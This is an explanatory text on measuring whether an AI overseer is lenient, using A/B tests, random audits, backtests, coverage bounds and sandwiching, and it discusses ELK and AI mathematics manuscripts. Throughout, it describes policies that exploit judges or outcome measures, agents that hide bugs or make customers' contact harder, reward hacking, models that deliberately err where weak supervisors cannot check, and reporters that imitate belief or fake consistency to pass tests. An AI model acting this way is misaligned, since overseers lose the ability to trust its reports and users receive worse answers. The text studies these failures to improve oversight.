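When a new checkpoint raises the pass rate by three points, a developer usually wants to know whether outcomes will improve too, not just whether accepted answers turn out well. High agreement between the overseer and experts does not establish that outcomes will improve. An update might fix the answers to twenty rare questions and break the answer to one common question. On a test with one copy of each question, the pass rate would rise even if the overseer agreed with experts on every answer, although most users would be worse off. The update might also make every answer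 slower or longer, which an overseer that checks only correctness would miss.

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, therefore treats each change to a system as one data point. For every past change, a company records how much the judge's score and the real outcome each changed. It measures the real outcome with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. If changes that raise the score more also tend to improve the outcome more, the score has *trial-level surrogacy*. The term comes from medicine, where a drug can improve a blood test without helping patients live longer.

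Schultzberg proves that a score can predict outcomes perfectly well within each experiment and still fail to predict which changes will help. In the proof's example, users with higher scores have better outcomes in half of the experiments and worse outcomes in the other half. Every change raises the score, but each is equally likely to help or harm.

If the judge treats the two versions differently, the pass rate can also fall when the answers improve. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and the new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge is three percentage points less likely to pass good answers written in the new version's style, the pass rate falls by 0.25 percentage points.

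### Using past changes to predict the next one

With enough past changes, a company can estimate how likely a given score gain is to come with a worse outcome. Schultzberg uses this estimate to decide whether to release a change, drop it, or run an A/B test. The main example allows a 10% risk of error and assumes that score gains explain 60% of the variation in outcome gains. Under the resulting rule, the company releases changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and tests the rest. Only about 20% of changes can be decided without an A/B test, even though the assumed relationship is fairly strong.

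Two mistakes can distort the estimate. Ignoring measurement noise makes the relationship look weaker. In this example, the share of variation explained would appear to be 24% instead of 60%. Combining different kinds of change can make the relationship look stronger. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score predicts nothing, but it appears to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined, because one group has higher scores and better outcomes overall. The same thing could easily happen in a training run. Early updates may improve both the pass rate and the outcomes a lot, while later ones improve neither very much. The two would then move together across the whole run, even if late gains in the pass rate did not predict outcomes.

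Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article. After filtering, the data included 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked. After correction for noise, differences in the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The rule required a rating increase of 134 points to release a headline without an A/B test. Because the scale had only 100 points, the rule sent all 183 changes to a test.

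This result probably arose because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline can attract clicks by leaving out the point. Noise does not explain it, since both measurements were fairly precise. The test therefore shows that the rule rejects an uninformative score, but it is not evidence that language-model judges in general fail to predict outcomes. The test also included only 9 to 27 changes of each type, too few to rule out a relationship within one type.

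Another comparison with real outcomes found a somewhat stronger link, though it looked at individual conversations rather than changes. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade 60 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service on seven qualities, then compared the grades with which customers had paid. The overall grade correlated with payment at 0.27. The grade for discovering what the customer needed reached 0.37, while the grade for remembering earlier details was close to zero (0.02). Giving more weight to the useful grades raised the overall correlation to 0.35, but this was measured on the same conversations that had suggested the weights, so the improvement may not hold elsewhere.

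An earlier pilot with 14 conversations found that better grades correlated with *fewer* sales. Chen and colleagues traced this largely to mixing human and AI sellers. The human conversations came from completed sales and the AI ones did not, so any difference in grades between them looked like a link between grades and sales. A developer who pools outcomes from several policies can make the same mistake.

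### Why drift stays hidden without random audits

A company that relies on the release rule ships changes with large score gains without an A/B test. It can still see how users are doing, but without a comparison group it can't tell what a change contributed. If large score gains stop producing better outcomes, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal this, because they cover only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that data from those tests alone are compatible with any rate of harmful releases from 0% to 100%.

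The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the releases anyway. Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per period. From the seventh period on, larger true score gains above two points went with worse outcomes, as might happen if a system had learned to exploit the judge.

| | No audits | Random audits of 40% of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence monitored | The remaining A/B tests | A/B tests on the audited releases |
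| Runs in which the monitor caught the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Runs with a false alarm beforehand | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Harmful releases per run after the problem began | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were harmful, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. With audits, the median time to detection was 3.5 periods, which at 19 releases per period meant fewer than 30 audited changes. The audits don't have to delay releases, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

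The 96% figure comes from a simulation with one kind of failure and a model that was correct until the failure began. A smaller or more gradual change would take longer to catch. A lower audit rate would also detect the failure, but more slowly. Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question. The simulation re-estimated the rule while it ran, so its false-alarm limit is only a rough guide.

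For the same reason, developers should check outcomes during a training run even when the evidence seems clear. A checkpoint's pass rate can jump because the overseer has suddenly become lenient, even if the model has not improved. The developer should pick some of the apparently successful checkpoints at random, divide new tasks at random between each of them and its predecessor, and compare the outcomes.

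### Outcomes from an earlier policy

Outcomes reflect the policy that gave the answers, and training may have changed it a lot since. In a six-week run with the delays assumed earlier, only about a fifth of the bad answers that the overseer passed on the first day would have failed by the last day. Old outcomes cannot show that today's false-pass rate is low, for the same reason that old expert labels can't. Evidence of a problem stays useful for longer. If outcomes show that the overseer was passing a certain kind of error two months ago, training has been rewarding that error ever since, and the current policy probably makes it more often.

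Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, offer a way to test whether older evidence still applies. The developer first uses one policy's answers to learn what outcome to expect for each judge score. For a new policy, the developer collects a small sample of real outcomes and calculates the average of

actual outcome − outcome expected from the judge's score

If the new policy's outcomes are, on average, clearly worse than the judge's scores predicted, the scores now overstate its quality. The developer then has to re-estimate the relationship between scores and outcomes or stop making claims about the policy's quality.

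Landesberg and Narayan tested this kind of check on 4,961 prompts with five policies. The relationship between scores and outcomes that they learned from the first policy held for three others, but not for one they had instructed to be unhelpful. On average, that policy's answers were 0.31 worse than their scores implied, and the test flagged it. However, they used GPT-5's grades in place of real outcomes, and the unhelpful policy was an extreme case. A policy that gradually learns to exploit an overseer would cause a smaller shift at first. With 100 outcomes that are each either good or bad, the margin of error is around 8 to 10 percentage points, so a shift of 5 points would usually go unnoticed.

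The test also can't be run until the new policy's outcomes arrive. It works best with outcomes that arrive within days, such as a failed build or a returning customer, while slower outcomes from the same answers accumulate.

### Backtesting on questions from the past

*Backtesting* avoids the wait by using events that have already happened. The developer gives the current policy a question as it stood on a past date, has the overseer judge the answer, and looks up what happened next. The developer can therefore check the current policy's answers against outcomes immediately, including answers the overseer rejected.

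The models' pretraining data may include the outcomes used in the backtest. If the overseer has memorized that a drug failed its trial, it can reject an optimistic forecast about that drug without evaluating the reasoning. Suppose an overseer would pass half of all bad forecasts about future events. If it has memorized the outcomes for 40% of the bad forecasts in the backtest and rejects all of those, its measured false-pass rate will be 30% instead of 50%. If the policy has also memorized outcomes, it will give fewer bad answers, and the backtest will contain fewer of the errors it is meant to test the overseer on.

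Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several less obvious leaks:

- The choice of questions can give away the answer. If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, and the question has already resolved, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had such giveaways.
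- Search engines let later information through. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.
- A model may know about events after its stated cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. GPT-4o denied knowing about a meeting in November 2023 until the researchers told it that its cutoff was later, and then it gave the exact date. It could have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

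The Sudan question is another case of uneven delay. A dataset that keeps only resolved questions includes those where a war has started but leaves out those where peace has held so far and the deadline has not passed. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the developer could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with nine models on 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the instructions failed. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes the failure to models being unable to tell reliably when they learned something. Its method splits a forecast's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and has the model rewrite the forecast using only the claims that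 pass.

### Measuring how much leakage helps

The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about events a year later, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of forecasts and outcomes can distinguish the two without outside information.

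They also show that a little leakage goes a long way. If a leaked outcome moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the truth, the Brier score improves by

(honest Brier score) × w(2 − w)

If a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gives 40% to an event that happened, its Brier score is 0.36. Half-remembering the outcome (w = 0.5) moves the forecast to 70% and the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement from complete knowledge. By this formula, leakage improves the score most on questions where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. An overseer is also most likely to pass a bad answer on those questions, so a leaky backtest hides leniency where it would be worst.

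To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's news articles stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's did not. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

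Their preferred test looks for a sudden change at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge fades gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at a particular date, so a sudden change there suggests leakage. GPT-5.5 showed one at its December 2025 cutoff, where its advantage fell by 0.078. Three other leading models showed no significant change at their cutoffs, but even the most sensitive tests in that comparison could have missed an effect of 0.05. A second method compares the model with another whose knowledge fades at the same rate but which cannot have seen the outcomes. A much weaker comparison model makes leakage look larger than it is.

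The safest questions are those that resolved after both the overseer and the policy were fixed. Paleka and colleagues note that a model's weights can't contain anything from after its release date, even when its stated cutoff is wrong. But a newly trained overseer has hardly any such questions, and those few resolved quickly. A backtest that is free of leaked answers can therefore seldom cover slow outcomes.

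### Training on outcomes

Recent work also uses past outcomes to train forecasters. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, filtering its searches to keep out later information. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to show which is better. The survey *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%.

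A developer could train an overseer's confidence the same way, but several problems would carry over. The survey warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One cause, an explanation *AlphaBet* (2026) attributes to Bereket and Leskovec, is that standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If an event has an 80% chance and the forecast is 80%, the Brier score pushes the forecast up slightly the four times in five that the event happens, and down four times as hard when it doesn't, so the pushes cancel out on average. Dividing by the spread makes the pushes equal in size, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecast drifts towards 100%. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a forecaster by subtracting only the group's average from each reward, which avoids this cause of drift.

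Models can also exploit the reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model on examples of complete reasoning.

Outcomes that the overseer has trained on cannot serve as an independent check, so the developer should train on earlier events and test on later ones. Splitting the questions at random is not enough, because an overseer that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries, even if no training question mentioned them.

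### Outcomes that are noisy or easy to game

A good decision can turn out badly, so a failed prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast was bad or that the overseer was wrong to accept it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 70% will not happen.

The same is true of medical advice. Suppose 80% of patients recover after good advice and 60% after bad advice, and an answer is equally likely to be good or bad. If the patient recovers, the probability that the advice was good rises only to 57%. If the patient does not, it falls to 33%. Neither result is enough to judge that answer, and using the patient's outcome as its reward would mostly reward luck.

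Such outcomes can still reveal leniency, but only if the developer has many of them. If a fifth of the accepted advice is bad, 76% of patients will recover. With 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the share of bad advice is about ±13 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 if each outcome showed for certain whether the advice was good. Getting the margin down to ±2.5 points would take more than 28,000 patients.

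Many outcomes can also provide little evidence if they all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 that treats the result of the 2024 American election as certain and bases all its other forecasts on it. If the election is a toss-up, this forecaster has an even chance of beating one that reports honest probabilities or failing on every related question. Similarly, an overseer that accepted hundreds of answers based on the same assumption would look very strict if the assumption proved true and very lenient if it proved false. Testing on several separate periods helps, provided that the forecast dates change along with the outcome dates.

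A policy can learn to improve an outcome measure without giving better answers. A support agent could reduce the number of returning customers by making it harder to get in touch. A coding agent could write programs that hide their errors, so that users report fewer bugs. A policy can also exploit a fixed horizon. If bad passes take an average of 180 days to fail, about 61% of them have not failed by day 90 and count as good under a 90-day rule. If the developer rewards the policy when its answers last 90 days without failing, training will favour errors that take longer to appear. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the outcome out of the reward, following some answers well past the horizon, and comparing measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as bug reports and the results of a search for bugs in a random sample of accepted programs.

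## How much the checks can show where no expert can judge

Every check so far leaves out some of the answers the overseer accepts. Experts cannot judge some of them, many will never have an observable outcome, and most do not contradict any other answer. *Coverage* is the share of accepted answers on which a given check could reveal an error. It can be much larger than the share actually checked. If experts can judge all of a week's 80,000 accepted answers, a random audit of 200 covers all 80,000, because any of them could have been sampled.

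### What could expose a bad answer

A developer can estimate coverage by drawing a random sample of passes and asking, for each one, what would reveal a mistake.

| Accepted answer | What could expose it if it is bad | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis from an ordinary scan | An expert | Mistakes that most experts share |
| A forecast of next year's wheat harvest | A later outcome | Whether the reasoning was sound or the forecaster was lucky |
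| Two incompatible estimates of the same quantity | Their contradiction | Which estimate is wrong, or whether both are |
| A forty-year research plan in a field no one fully understands | Nothing now available | Everything |

Many answers fit more than one row, so adding the shares would count those answers more than once. If experts could judge 30 of every 100 passes and outcomes will settle 20, with 10 in both groups, coverage is 40% rather than 50%.

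Contradictions don't count towards this 40%, because an answer that contradicts nothing may still be bad.

Coverage is also easy to overestimate. An expert who misses a flaw usually believes they have judged the answer correctly, so the developer will count that answer as covered. A second expert with the same training may well miss the same flaw.

### The range that coverage allows

Let c be the coverage, e the share of covered passes that are bad, and u the share of the remaining passes that are bad. The overall bad share is

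b = ce + (1 − c)u

Nobody can measure u, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so

ce ≤ b ≤ ce + (1 − c)

If the checks cover 40% of passes (c = 0.4) and 5% of the covered passes are bad (e = 5%), somewhere between 2% and 62% of all passes are bad. The range is 60 points wide because any share of the uncovered 60% could be bad. If e comes from five bad answers among 100 labelled ones, sampling error widens the range to about 1% to 64%. Labelling more covered passes would reduce the sampling error, but if e stayed at 5%, it would narrow the range only to 2% to 62%.

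Repairing the overseer doesn't help much either. If the developer retrains it on expert labels until e falls to 1%, the share of passes that are bad could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 60.4%. If e stays at 5%, the developer would need coverage of about 95% to guarantee that at most 10% of passes are bad.

Contradictions can raise the lower end of the range. Suppose ten of the 60 uncovered passes form five contradictory pairs. At least one pass in each pair must be bad, so at least five are bad and the range becomes 7% to 62%.

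Coverage can also fall during training. If the policy starts giving more answers that no one can check, and c drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the range widens to 1–81%. An audit of the covered passes would still give 5%. A developer should therefore record how many sampled answers the experts declined to judge, as well as how many they rejected.

### Assuming that errors carry over

To get a narrower range, the developer has to assume something about the uncovered passes. One option is to assume that they are at most k times as likely to be bad as the covered ones. The upper end then becomes ce + (1 − c)ke:

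| k | Highest overall bad share, with c = 0.4 and e = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 62% |

If the use can tolerate 10%, everything depends on whether k is below about 2.7.

It could easily be higher, even if the overseer is equally strict everywhere. For example, suppose an overseer has a true-pass rate s of 0.9 and a false-pass rate f of 0.1. If 68% of the policy's answers to checkable questions are good, about 5% of the passes there are bad. The uncheckable questions are probably harder. If only 30% of the answers to them are good, about 21% of those passes are bad, so k is about 4 and the overall bad share is 14%.

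The developer can still see the pass rate on the uncheckable questions. In this example it is 34%, compared with 64% on the checkable ones. If s and f carry over, the correction formula from the expert audits correctly estimates that 30% of the answers are good. If the overseer instead passes 64% on both sets, either the policy is just as good at the harder, uncheckable questions or the overseer is more lenient on them. The estimate therefore depends on s and f being the same for both sets, and there is a well-known argument against relying on that assumption.

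### Strict only where people can check

The argument comes from the report on latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. In their vault example, no label can distinguish a truthful reporter from one that predicts people's beliefs, because the two differ only where people can't tell what happened. For an overseer, this would mean that e = 0 while u could be as high as 100%, so even a perfect audit would give no information about k.

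The argument shows only that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it fails. Any possible failure is enough to defeat the method, "regardless of how likely that is". They also consider it plausible at first sight that a model trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

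Which reporter a model learns may depend on which is simpler, and that could change with the model's size. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs needs a model of how people reason, while one that reports the truth needs a translation from the model's internal concepts into human ones. For a small model the translation may be short, so training could favour honesty. As the model grows, the translation may become longer while the description of human reasoning stays the same length, so that predicting beliefs eventually becomes the simpler solution. An experiment on small models could therefore find honest generalization that would not occur in larger ones.

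Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation time. A truthful reporter can reuse the large model's inferences about what is going on, while a reporter that predicts a person's beliefs has to compute what that person would conclude. They could not rule out that a dataset exists on which the truthful reporter is reliably faster.

### Better-equipped evaluators

One way to raise coverage is to improve the judgment of the people who supply the verdicts. Christiano and colleagues tried this in several rounds, but each time a reporter could match the better labels by simulating a better-informed person. AI assistants may also be unable to teach people enough, because training a network to predict something can take far fewer resources than understanding it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a system that can explain why a particular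 protein folds as it does might be much more expensive to train than one that predicts how proteins fold. A developer could then run out of budget before the assistants had explained everything the policy uses.

One strategy in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if no scientist would have found it. In the worst case, that model has no part corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopt it can predict the footage from a vault's camera perfectly and still can't say whether the diamond is there.

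The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One family of them, described in the center's *ELK prize results*, is almost exactly an extrapolated overseer. The developer collects judgments from a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), trains on all of them, and hopes that the model generalizes to the truth. The center objects that the model may instead learn H(M), for some M greater than N, which is a better evaluator than any in the data but can still be fooled. If H(M) is simpler to compute than the truth, nothing in training pushes the model beyond H(M).

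A developer could label each judgment with its number n, so that the model has to reproduce the mistakes of the weaker overseers and can't settle on a single H(M). The Alignment Research Center expects such a model to learn how the judgments were produced for each n. If the developer then asks for an n that the process could never have produced, the model has to infer an explanation, and the most likely one may be an accident. For example, if nobody in the data is more than 95% reliable, the best explanation for a labeler who is 99.9% reliable might be that someone copied the answer key. An open problem has no answer key to copy, so it's unclear what the model would predict.

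### Why consistency penalties don't settle it

Consistency checks need no expert, so they seem suited to checking the uncovered passes. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter for inconsistent answers across cases. For example, tampering may be obvious in one recording and invisible in a nearly identical one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only in the first recording is probably predicting what people would notice.

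Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. It is less clear whether this strategy would be easier than honesty, since the reporter must keep its answers consistent across cases it cannot see. They describe their argument as "very far from watertight".

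Several prize entries tried variations. In one, a robber hides a theft behind a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The robber raises the screen faster on each attempt, and on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, and a truthful reporter describes them the same way. A reporter that predicts beliefs reports nine thefts and then says that the diamond is safe. The proposal was to penalize such sudden changes. The Alignment Research Center replied that a truthful reporter might jump even more, because a tiny change inside a model can represent a large change in the world, just as adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

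That objection is weaker against a test that a developer builds by hand. An expert could write a proof with a known gap, then produce ten versions that hide the gap progressively better. The correct verdict is the same for all ten. If the overseer starts passing the proof at about the point where its labelers would stop noticing the gap, it is probably predicting what they would believe. But the expert has to understand the gap, and an overseer that imitates a better evaluator might change its verdict only when the gap is hidden better than the expert can hide it.

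Agreement among several models isn't reliable evidence that their answers are true. If training tends to produce models that predict what people believe, those models will agree with one another, and selecting for agreement will remove any truthful model that disagrees with them.

Another entry changed a model's internal state so that it answered one question differently, then asked people whether its other answers had changed sensibly. The center described a reporter that detects the interference, treats it as a request to imagine a different situation, and predicts what a person would say about that situation. Its answers pass every consistency test by construction. Nobody has observed a model doing this, and it would be an elaborate strategy to learn by chance, but the example shows that passing such tests can't prove honesty.

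### Reviewing any answer at random

In counterfactual oversight, which Christiano proposed before the vault example, a random draw decides whether people will review an answer at length, and the draw happens only after the system has answered. Since the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well only on the answers that people will review. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* notes that overseers can also reduce their errors by thinking longer about each decision, which is practical if they review only a few.

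The draw can correct the reward as well as measure it. Suppose that people review each answer with probability p. The policy normally receives the overseer's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and when people review the answer, the developer uses

reward = overseer's verdict + (reviewers' verdict − overseer's verdict) / p

On average, this reward equals the reviewers' verdict. With p = 1%, in 99 cases out of 100 a bad answer that the overseer passes earns a reward of 1. In the remaining case it earns −99, so its average reward is zero. These rare, large penalties make training noisy, and the audit still needs a separate random sample.

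Reviewers can err even in a long review. If they were always right, the developer would have full coverage at 1% of the cost. Suppose instead that they recognize four in five bad passes and never fail a good one. If they find that 8% of passes are bad, the true share is 10%. The developer can make that correction only if it knows that reviewers catch four in five, and measuring that would take a still better reviewer. Otherwise, it knows only that at least 8% of passes are bad.

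Training makes this worse over time. The corrected reward averages zero for a bad answer that reviewers recognize, but it is still 1 every time for one they don't. Training therefore gradually removes the recognizable errors and leaves the others, so the measured share of bad answers can fall to zero while the true share grows. Random review makes e accurate only for the answers people could judge with enough time.

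It may help to vary how long reviewers have. If they find 4% of passes bad after an hour, 6% after a day and 9% after a week, they would find more errors with more time, and the one-hour figure understates how lenient the overseer is. If the results are 4%, 5% and 5%, there may be no errors left, or the reviewers may have reached the limit of what they can see. The extrapolated overseer was supposed to detect errors beyond that limit, and random review cannot show whether it does.

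### Rehearsals with hidden experts

A developer can get some evidence about k by choosing a subject that has experts, training the overseer only on non-experts' verdicts, and then comparing the overseer's passes with the experts' labels. Ajeya Cotra called this design *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the people who train it and that of the experts who check the result.

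In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of assisted judgment. Participants answered exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read, and could chat with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model did alone and than they did without it. So assistance can extend what people can judge, at least on questions with an answer key. Bowman and colleagues did not train an overseer on the assisted verdicts, or train a policy against such an overseer.

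The weak-to-strong experiments that Burns, Leike and colleagues published in 2023 come closer. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured

gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance on language tasks and what GPT-4 would achieve with correct labels. In reward modelling, the task most like an overseer's, strong models recovered only about 10% of the gap. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels would be right 70% of the time, a strong model trained on the weak model's labels would be right 61% of the time.

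Burns and colleagues also pointed out that these results look better than they should, because a small model's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to imitate, while future models will have learned a great deal about how people err. Imitating the supervisor, which is the failure in the vault example, could then be much easier than it was in the experiments.

A later paper, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), found a version of that failure in strong models trained on weak models' labels when a second goal conflicted with the first. The strong models gained reward on the second goal by making mistakes on cases that they could have got right but the weak models could not. The effect grew with the difference in ability. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise in an ordinary run.

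The evidence is mixed on how well reward models judge new kinds of question. Clymer and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, trained reward models on some kinds of instruction and tested them on others, then collected the most difficult combinations in a benchmark called GENIES. By default, the models often failed to learn to judge whether an answer followed the instruction, and preferred text that resembled ordinary internet writing. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that reward models trained on easier competition mathematics problems could still usefully score solutions to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers. It ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, and found that training on easy questions often carried over poorly to much harder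 ones.

None of these experiments used an extrapolated overseer. A developer who has one could run the same kind of rehearsal with it, but would need many hidden labels. For example, if 10 of 200 passes are bad on each side, labelled and hidden, k could still be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.3.

The result is also limited to questions that experts could judge and non-experts couldn't, whereas the developer wants to know about questions that experts can't judge. The Alignment Research Center raises the same difficulty about training in simulations where the truth is known, since a reporter may translate honestly there and behave differently in the real world. A developer could rehearse twice, once with novices as the labelers and once with competent practitioners, and see whether k grows. If k rises from 1.5 to 3, the developer can reasonably fear a further rise. If k stays at 1.5, that is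 encouraging, but the developer is still extrapolating from two points.

### Mathematics that few people can check

AI mathematics is a current example, because a computer can fully check some of the answers, while almost no one can judge others. The published manuscripts are answers rather than an overseer's verdicts, but an extrapolated overseer would have to judge answers like these.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

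The first errors emerged within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts.

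The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, and adding all 14 revisions gives 2.4%. Both figures are lower limits, because subtle errors take longer to find. At most 58% could be bad, assuming that every result with a Lean proof is right, that nobody has checked the others, and that results and manuscripts are roughly comparable. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His informed guess is probably the best evidence available so far about the results without Lean proofs.

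The way OpenAI chose the manuscripts could have increased the share of bad ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can solve 350 of them and proposes a wrong solution to each of the others. A check that passes 95% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones would let through about 333 correct and 37 wrong, so about a tenth of the solutions that passed would be wrong. Choosing by significance could raise that share further, since a false proof of a famous conjecture looks more significant than a correct proof of a minor one.

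### What a formal proof covers

Even a Lean proof shows less than it seems to. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compared the two and found that the code does not faithfully translate the paper. The Lean versions of several results often assume stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written versions. A proof that works under a stronger condition may fail under a weaker one, so checking the Lean code does not guarantee that the written argument is right.

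This probably doesn't overturn the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, an overseer that accepted "the problem is solved" would be right, but the Lean proof could not show whether an overseer that accepted "this paper proves it" was right. A developer who relies on formal proofs should record which statement the computer checked and have a person confirm that it matches the one the overseer accepted.

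Coverage also depends on how answers are written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible, so he could not check the answer despite his expertise. Training a policy on rewards from a simulated overseer does not particularly encourage writing that humans can follow, so it could reduce coverage even on questions that experts understand well.

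How much gets checked can also depend on who has access. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, no one else can look for errors.

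When no expert is available, people can ask another model. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the manuscripts, and it described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That may be correct, but how far to trust the verdict depends on the model's error rates on research mathematics, and measuring those requires manuscripts already known to be right or wrong.

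A developer could use the release to measure an overseer by showing it the written arguments without the Lean proofs. Where the Lean code matches the paper, the correct verdict is a pass, so the share of these arguments that the overseer passes would give its true-pass rate s. The test would not give the false-pass rate f, because a missing Lean proof doesn't make an argument wrong, and three withdrawn manuscripts with one error between them are far too few to estimate it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If OpenAI also published the failed attempts, experts could identify the first mistake in a few hundred of them, and a developer could test an overseer on real wrong proofs.
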